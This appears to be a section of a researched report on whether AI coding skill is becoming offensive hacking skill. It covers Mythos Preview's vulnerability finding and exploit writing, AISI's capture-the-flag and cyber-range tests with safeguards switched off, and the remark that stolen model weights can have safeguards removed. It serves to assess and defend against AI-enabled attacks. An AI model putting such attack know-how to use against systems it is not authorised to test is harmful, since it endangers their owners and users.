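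Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the newest models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

### Speed, cost and copies

On the tasks they can do, models are clearly faster than people, partly because they often write a whole program in one go. Whether they are cheaper depends on the size of the job.

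The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared AI models with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By METR's rough estimate, human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each 1 per cent improvement. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved on the record by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR calculated that models were better value than a person only below a certain budget, which ranged from zero to $3,300 depending on the model. AI was cheaper than people for small improvements but not for large ones. Newer models might do better, and the record was already so good that further gains were hard for anyone.

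Heavy use of AI agents is expensive. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI presumably pays less than that for its own product, but $23,000 a day is well above a researcher's salary, and the company evidently thinks the spending is worthwhile.

A model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. METR starts about 1,000 runs to evaluate a single model, and in theory they take a day. But extra copies help only with work that divides into separate pieces. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour math problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand copies could search a thousand programs for mistakes in the time one copy takes to search one, but they could not build a large program a thousand times faster, because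 its parts have to fit together and some must be built before others.

### More code, but not as much more software

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The figure for May was above 80 per cent of merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's programs. Neither figure measures AI's skill, because a model can write every line while an engineer decides what to build, throws out the bad attempts and checks the rest.

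Studies of output are more informative. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes accepted into a program. By April 2026 the average active developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI.

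The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this encourages people to split the same work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, so quality did not drop suddenly. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and attributed a rise of about 46 per cent to AI. Two other methods gave smaller effects that might be due to chance, though the team thinks these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

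Starting to use AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code the company had begun since 2022. In older code, the estimated gain was about 12 per cent, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the software that hospitals and utilities depend on is old, so they may benefit less than this company did.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

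In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

Both studies can be right, because writing code is only one stage in making software. People also decide what to build, review it, test it and get it to customers. Suppose writing code takes a share s of the total work and becomes k times faster while everything else stays the same. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

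1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

A rise of 180 per cent makes k equal to 2.8. If s is 36 per cent, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1.3, which matches the 30 per cent rise in releases. Even if writing code took no time, output would rise by only 56 per cent. The calculation crudely treats activity as speed, but it explains why a company can have a lot of AI-written code and ship only a little more than before. He and colleagues counted changes at an early stage of this process, and acknowledge that their checks do not show what the added code was worth.

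Faster code-writing might speed up an attack more than it speeds up a product, because an attacker does not need a colleague's approval, documentation or satisfied customers.

### Forecasts

*AI 2027* depicts a superhuman coder arriving in 2027, but its writers did not all expect one that year. *Comments on AI 2027* gives the forecasters' median dates as 2028, 2030 and 2033. For the scenario's own forecasters, 2027 was roughly the single most likely year, but a long tail of later possibilities made the medians later.

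For some months, the evidence seemed to support the later dates. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought very fast progress might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's was between two and three hours. At the end of the year, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast later, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, now said "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent.

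In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they had lost confidence in time horizons as a basis for them. They wrote that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

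The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather use alone than employ a team of the best human researchers without AI. This is a higher bar than superhuman coding, since a researcher must also choose which experiments to run. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate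 properly.

The group's forecast dates moved a couple of years later and back again within twelve months, so they are not a reliable guide to the exact year. Its members publish these revisions themselves and would probably agree. More cautious forecasters have not done better in 2026. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her median guess for the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. METR's latest result is a working week, right at the upper figure. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of developers' computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

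The sceptics have a better case about what the horizons leave out. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* argues that real engineering takes a lot of intelligence to set priorities and communicate with teammates. Even a narrow assignment involves choosing which approach to try first, dividing the work among several agents and combining the results. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks and Epoch's office work fit this argument. It is a reason to expect that AI will take longer to become able to do the last part of a programmer's job than a straight line on METR's chart implies, but not that it will never do so.

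As of December 2026, AI is superhuman at set problems with answers that a computer can check. It is faster than people at the tasks it can do and cheaper for many small ones, and its owner can run as many copies as their chips allow. Working alone, it cannot yet carry out long projects better than the best engineers. The best public models succeed half the time on well-defined tasks that would take a person about a week, but on the messier tasks inside an AI company they manage a few hours' worth of work. So no public model is yet the superhuman coder described in AI 2027, which must be able to do any task. The weak form of Hogarth's claim, about lower barriers, does not depend on such a coder. The strong form may not fully depend on one either, because writing an exploit has a clear test of success, which makes it more like solving a contest problem than running a software company.

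## Why would skill at writing code become skill at attacking systems?

Programmers spend much of their working day finding out why a program does something its author did not intend. Attackers look for unintended behaviour too. A login page is meant to admit only authorised users, so if some odd input lets a stranger in, the page has a vulnerability. To find it, someone has to follow what the code does, including in cases its author never thought about.

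Software makers have long searched for flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of random inputs and wait for it to crash. Fuzzers reach some parts of a program much better than others. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that skilled researchers find the flaws fuzzers miss by reasoning through the source code, but that the work is slow and few people can do it. Mozilla now considers Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as good at this work as the world's best researchers.

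*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Anthropic to find vulnerabilities that is ordinary debugging except for the word "vulnerability" in the request. The researchers put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet, and asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and tried again if it was wrong. It finished either with nothing to report or with a bug report and a demonstration.

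### Why a checkable answer helps

The demonstration matters because a computer can often check it. Many serious flaws make a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and a standard tool detects this when it happens. Carlini and colleagues had earlier sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found this way, and all of them were real. The faulty login page is harder to check because the program never does anything that a tool would flag.

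An exploit is even easier to check than a flaw, because it works if it lets someone do what the program is supposed to prevent. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan argues that AI can take over a task on a large scale if it can search for solutions without human help and check them quickly and accurately. Exploit-writing meets both conditions. He gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in a small program that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages. They wrote more than 40 different exploits, mostly in less than an hour per challenge, and an attempt with Opus cost about $30. The equivalent programs in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times larger and more complex, so his result gave reason to expect success there but did not prove it.

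Automatic checking also makes a low success rate useful. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. The true figures are lower for copies of one model, because they tend to miss the same things. Without an automatic checker, someone would have to read 300 reports to find a successful one. Checkable answers also suit reinforcement learning, as they do in programming contests.

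Models also start with a lot of relevant knowledge. *Vulnerability research* is the work of finding security flaws. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* points out that most exploits build on documented kinds of bug, which frontier models have already learned about from their training text.

### Why the same work serves repair and attack

A working exploit shows a software maker that a reported flaw is real and how much damage it could do. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. From reading the code, they would probably have judged that the system's standard defences made the flaw harmless. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the machine, which showed that the defences did not apply there.

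A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them which code was wrong and they can then attack machines that have not installed it. Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws that already had patches. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Anthropic is optimistic because a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands is also very good at finding flaws for the people who can fix them.

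Repair still takes more work than attack. An exploit has to work only once, while a patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else and then reach every affected machine.

### Does the skill really carry over?

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack systems. According to Carlini and colleagues, its abilities came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at patching. Outsiders can't inspect the training, so this rests on the company's word. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI drew a similar conclusion after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI sees such skills as a by-product of broader progress.

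AI models have also improved at hacking and software tasks at similar rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of hacking tasks the best models complete 80 per cent of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, close to the 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. This could be because one skill produces the other, or because developers trained models on both. METR's tasks also include some cybersecurity, so the two measurements overlap.

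AI models' ability to exploit flaws has not improved steadily alongside their ability to find and fix them. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. When the company asked the model to turn already-patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, given the same test a month later, succeeded 181 times.

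A model's ability to attack systems can jump without any new kind of skill, because an exploit often needs many steps to work in sequence. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60 per cent of the time completes all ten in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, while a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes all ten in about 60 attempts in a hundred. These numbers are only illustrative, but they are a reason to expect that general improvements in coding can produce attack skills quite suddenly.

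### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release, giving access only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could fix their programs first. Carlini and colleagues reported that it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was 27 years old. More than 99 per cent still had no patch, so Anthropic published details of very few.

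Mozilla's results are the easiest to assess, because Mozilla fixed the flaws itself. Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of the model had found. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) classifies 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Part of the increase came from better tools for directing the models and filtering out false reports, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two models. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

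Ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a "high severity" flaw, but an attacker could not necessarily use that flaw to take over a computer. Firefox confines each website to a closed compartment, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out. Mozilla generally doesn't write exploits to test which flaws attackers could use, because it would rather spend the time on fixes. The model also repeatedly tried to escape through a route that engineers had already closed by changing the design, and it failed each time, according to Mozilla's logs.

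Anthropic has published the two main sets of figures for other open-source software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers the first weeks of Mythos Preview, and a public tally (2026) covers all Claude models up to November.

| Flaws in open-source software | Candidates | Reviewed | Found to be real | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview, to 22 May | 6,202 | 1,752 | 1,587 | 75 of 530 reported |
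| All severities, all Claude models, to 2 November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 6,009 | 629 of 5,087 reported |

In addition, about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software by May, by Anthropic's count.

More than nine in ten of the reviewed candidates were real, but their severity is less certain. In April, hired experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model on 89 per cent of 198 reports. By May, however, reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 of the 1,752 reviewed candidates, or 62 per cent, as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined flaws rated by both Claude and the software's own maintainers. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers know better whether an attacker could reach the faulty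 code, so their ratings deserve more weight. Even if only half of the findings the model rates as severe deserve that rating, that still leaves thousands.

The small number of patches has attracted more suspicion. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without details. In May the company had already said that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before disclosure, that it was probably missing some patches, and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The first reason has weakened, because the November figures still show patches for only about 12 per cent of reported flaws, although new reports keep arriving. The overload is probably the main cause, since Mozilla, which has paid staff, fixed everything.

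Nothing Mozilla received was beyond an elite human researcher. The Firefox results are therefore evidence of expert skill in enormous quantity. They support the strong form of Hogarth's claim only as far as that quantity makes new attacks possible.

### Helping a person and working alone

A model can help an attacker or do the work itself. The FreeBSD flaw allows a rare direct comparison of the two. An independent research company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, but people had to guide the model. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit without help after the first request.

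When a model can work autonomously, the number of attacks one person can run is no longer limited by how many they can supervise. Autonomy also gives the most uplift to people who lack the expertise to help the model. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take control of a system remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

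The model's autonomy had limits. It scanned the core of Linux several thousand times and found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did succeed with attacks that start from an ordinary user account on the machine. People helped the model make some of the browser exploits more severe.

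### What more computing buys

A model's success also depends on how long its user lets it work. AI companies measure this in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Testers usually cap the number of tokens to save money. Older models gained little from a higher cap because they got stuck or lost track of what they had done.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular raised the limit on tokens per attempt and found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt under the larger limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

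The gains were roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

s(B) ≈ s(B₀) + k × log₂(B/B₀)

Here s is the success rate, B is the budget, B₀ is the starting budget and k is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model succeeding 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so k is about 5.4 percentage points. Gaining another 25 points would need a budget of 1.25 billion tokens. The samples were small, and AISI could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the tools around them.

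A large budget also pays for many attempts. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. If AISI's curve holds, though, spending twice as much as an opponent gains only a few percentage points.

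### Can small models do the same?

If attack skill comes from general progress, the most advanced models should be well ahead. AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, disputed this within days of the Mythos announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Fort, gave eight cheap or small models the faulty piece of FreeBSD code, explained its context, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one model explained it fully.

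Critics objected that finding a flaw in a few lines is easy once someone has picked out the lines. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the models received hints about what to look for. A reader also tried one model on the patched FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, and only one correctly judged the patched code safe every time. These false alarms matter because a model that flags all code as vulnerable is useless, even though it catches every flaw.

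*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from another security company, Semgrep, tested five models, three of them leading commercial ones, on the whole files containing the two flaws. With eight attempts at each flaw, none of the models found either one reliably. They did much better when given only the faulty function.

Fort answered with a larger experiment in *System Over Model*. He built a simple scanner that had a very cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano, examine each of the roughly 35,000 files in the core of FreeBSD, then review its own findings several times. Hundreds of candidates remained, and people and stronger AI tools checked the best 30 or 40. Some were real bugs that nobody had reported, including one about 26 years old whose severity was still undecided. All the experiments, run over a weekend, cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time. With the extra rounds of review,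 most of the models also stopped raising false alarms about the patched code. Fort acknowledges that the scanner would probably miss most of the more complex flaws his company has found by other means.

This mostly answers the objection about hand-picked code. It also weakens the link between skill at coding and skill at attack, since the cheap model found old flaws in an operating system but could not reliably format its own output. Good tools and a long search made up for much of its lack of skill. Everyone in this dispute sells a product, and each company's conclusion favours its own.

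Independent evidence suggests that Mythos Preview has a clearer lead in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit-writing, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. It found no clear evidence of a similar lead in discovery. Companies reported many more flaws after Mythos Preview's release, but they were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, even the sceptics' reports leave open the possibility that the model is better at building usable exploits.

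In spring 2026, a cheap model with a well-designed search could find many flaws, but turning them into working attacks on well-defended software still took a frontier model. Withholding that model therefore limited people's ability to build such attacks much more than their ability to find flaws.

### What coding skill does not supply

An exploit is only one part of an attack. The attacker also needs to know which programs the victim runs, which of them an outsider can reach, and where anything valuable is kept. Anthropic gave its model the software to search, but an attacker would have to work out the layout of a company's network, because companies don't publish it.

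The attacker must then get in, move from machine to machine, and remain there unnoticed. Heelan thinks this is a different kind of problem from exploit-writing. A model can safely test an exploit on its own copy of a program repeatedly, but inside someone else's network, one wrong step can alert the owner and end the operation, so the model cannot rely on trial and error. He compares this to the work of engineers who keep large online services running, who also cannot experiment freely because a mistake might delete the company's data. In his view, if AI companies manage to sell agents that do that job unaided, the same models can probably do much of an intruder's work.

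Tests have so far shown less about attacks on well-defended networks. In April AISI found that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out such attacks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. OpenAI models did better, breaking into AISI's hardest cyber range by December, but neither they nor Mythos Preview faced staff defending the network.

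Skill with code also doesn't give a model a reason to attack anyone. Mythos Preview looked for flaws and wrote exploits because Anthropic's staff asked it to. A reason is the easiest of the missing parts to supply, because anyone with access to a capable model needs only one sentence to ask it to attack a system, unless its safeguards block the request.

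## What have tests of AI hacking shown?

Since 2023, AISI has measured how well models hack, and it has repeatedly had to build harder tests. It now relies on two kinds. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness. A model can read the flag only by finding and exploiting the weakness, so a computer can mark the answer at once. In a cyber range, a model has to work its way through a whole simulated network.

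A model can be good at each skill the puzzles test and still fail to combine them. As AISI explains in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, real attacks involve dozens of steps across several machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. The attacker also has to decide what to try next, which a puzzle's designer has largely decided in advance.

### Single puzzles

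AISI grades its puzzles by the training a person would need to solve them, from beginner through apprentice and practitioner to expert. The best models succeeded on less than 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about 50 per cent by 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Also in 2025, a model for the first time completed an expert-level task, which can require ten years of experience. These figures come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems.

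In April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. The earlier figures of 9 and 50 per cent were for easier tasks, on which AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, compared with up to 50 million on the expert-level ones, so the three figures do not form a single trend. The change at expert level is striking on its own, since no model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

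OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well a few weeks later. Digital Today gives its success rate on the hardest tasks as 71.4 per cent, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. That gap is smaller than the one between the two figures AISI has published for Mythos Preview, 73 and 68.6 per cent, so it doesn't show which model is better. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one puzzle that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours. The puzzle involved working out how a program functions without seeing its source code.

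### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also uses puzzles to estimate a time horizon for hacking at an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. At the older rate, that would grow to about 45 minutes after one year and two hours after two. At the newer rate, it would grow to about 94 minutes after one year and nine hours after two.

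The newer estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. The task data are weaker. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

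Mythos Preview then solved all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the 2.5-million-token limit. Both models performed well above the earlier trend, but AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI keeps the token limit low because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a time horizon for them. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore applies to models on a tight token budget, and an attacker with money could spend more.

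### The first ranges

The Last Ones, the best known of AISI's earlier ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether an AI can break in.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, just past halfway.

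AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Luck could explain much of that difference. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would finish three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. Cooling Tower provides better evidence of improvement. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version's failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck earlier in the attack, among ordinary office computers.

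GPT-5.5 finished the simulation The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), or 3 of 10 according to AISI's later figures. By July, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, could nearly complete the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An attempt with Opus 4.6 that used all 100 million allowed tokens cost about $85.

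The ranges had no defenders and few defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built Zero Energy, a test network that was meant to be difficult. Its purpose, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), was to test whether a model could find its own way through a company network whose design had passed a security review and in which nobody had deliberately left a route for the attacker.

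Someone who builds a range with a planted route knows that a solution exists, and a clever contestant can guess that every oddity is there for a reason. Zero Energy had no planted route, so AISI did not know in advance that a model could win. If every model had failed, it might have been because the network was secure.

The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate zones for office work, network management and research. According to Help Net Security, its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software on each machine to detect attacks. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review the design. A model started with a connection to the network but no password or account. AISI told it to gain administrator control of the Windows computers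 in the research zone and gave it no further guidance.

AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated equipment fault stopped a twelfth run early, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to finishing The Last Ones, failed every time.

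If the model's true success rate were below about 78 per cent, it would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 independent runs. Twelve successes out of twelve are much firmer evidence than three out of ten, though they do not prove that the model always succeeds.

Press reports correctly give two different times for GPT-6.2 Astra because one is for its fastest run and the other is for its median run. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The median is the fairer figure to quote because it describes typical performance, although an attacker who runs several copies at once needs only the fastest to succeed.

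| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra could not improve on that success rate, but it was nearly three times faster than GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60 per cent less. Its median run used 73 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed for a single attempt at The Last Ones, so a huge token budget does not explain its success.

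How the models worked also surprised the testers. According to AISI's technical report, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The difference may be partly due to the design of the ranges, because a model following a planted route has less need to do research.

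### How much Zero Energy proves

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The test therefore measured what the models can do, and a member of the public who made the same request would probably be refused. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that when it tested attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who stole the model's file could remove those safeguards.

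The network had automatic protection on each machine, but no security team to read the alerts and no person or AI to shut the intruder out. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well on simulated computers, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrower than a criminal's, since a criminal would still have had to find the valuable files and either steal them or lock them and collect a ransom.

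The most awkward limit is that a network configuration error let the models reach internal systems directly, when AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. In the words Mathur quotes, they began "from a position of assumed compromise", security testers' term for an exercise that starts with the attacker already inside. They still had no login. The Last Ones also starts inside the network, so the error barely affects the comparison between the two ranges. But Zero Energy provides no evidence about the first stage of an attack, where many real attacks fail.

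The simulated company was also small, with all its computers on its own premises. AISI itself called this kind of network unusual, and most organisations now depend on outside cloud services to check logins and store data. The company had no real employees to fall for fraudulent emails and no forgotten old machines left unpatched, which made the test harder than real life in those respects. Haigh of the NCSC thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The hospitals that WannaCry hit did not have protections of this standard.

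Even so, AISI asks people to read the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Because the behaviour was new, AISI believes the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared", as quoted in The Jakarta Post. AISI did not try better tools around the model, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding it, any of which could improve the results. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it kept the models off the internet, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

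This is a good argument about the models' general ability but a weaker one about Zero Energy as AISI designed it, because the success rate might well have been below 100 per cent from the intended starting position. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to start some runs outside the network and others inside, which should settle the question.

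Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on token budgets, ran a separate test of GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that using the model for attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets. But the model did not successfully attack any "fully hardened targets". AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so the two organisations evidently use the word for different levels of protection.

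### Senator Warner's statement

In June 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's intelligence committee, said that Mythos had broken into almost all classified systems "in hours". This is a much bigger claim than any AISI has made. If it is literally true, it comes close to proving the strong form of Hogarth's claim, because a state's classified systems should be among its best protected.

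Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in the spring that the NSA was one of the few American agencies with access to Mythos Preview, while CISA, the civilian agency, had none. The NSA helps protect classified systems, so it had a good reason to try the model on them. Warner's position gives him access to secret briefings, so he may know of results that are not public. But the NSA's access to the model does not establish that a test took place or how it turned out.

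His statement is also too short to assess. "Broken into" could mean that the model started on the open internet and reached secret files, or that officials placed it inside a network, as AISI does, and it then gained more control than it should have had. The second reading is more likely because governments normally keep classified networks separate from the internet. A foreign attacker would still need a way to get the model, or its commands, onto those networks. "Almost all" could refer to all of the government's classified networks or to a sample chosen for an exercise. He also did not say how much help people gave the model, or whether anyone was trying to stop it.

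The published tests give reason to doubt the literal reading. In the spring, the newer version of Mythos Preview failed 4 of its 10 attempts at The Last Ones, a small network with no defenders. A model that fails there would be unlikely to defeat nearly every classified system within hours, unless those systems were weaker than their reputation or the test was easier than it sounds. Either is possible. Owners of isolated networks may rely on the isolation and be slow to install patches, which would leave plenty of old flaws for an intruder who starts inside.

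Warner's claim therefore suggests that American officials had seen something that alarmed them, but it can't be used as a measurement. Although AISI's results are less dramatic, AISI has stated the number of runs, the starting position and the conditions, including those that make its result look weaker.

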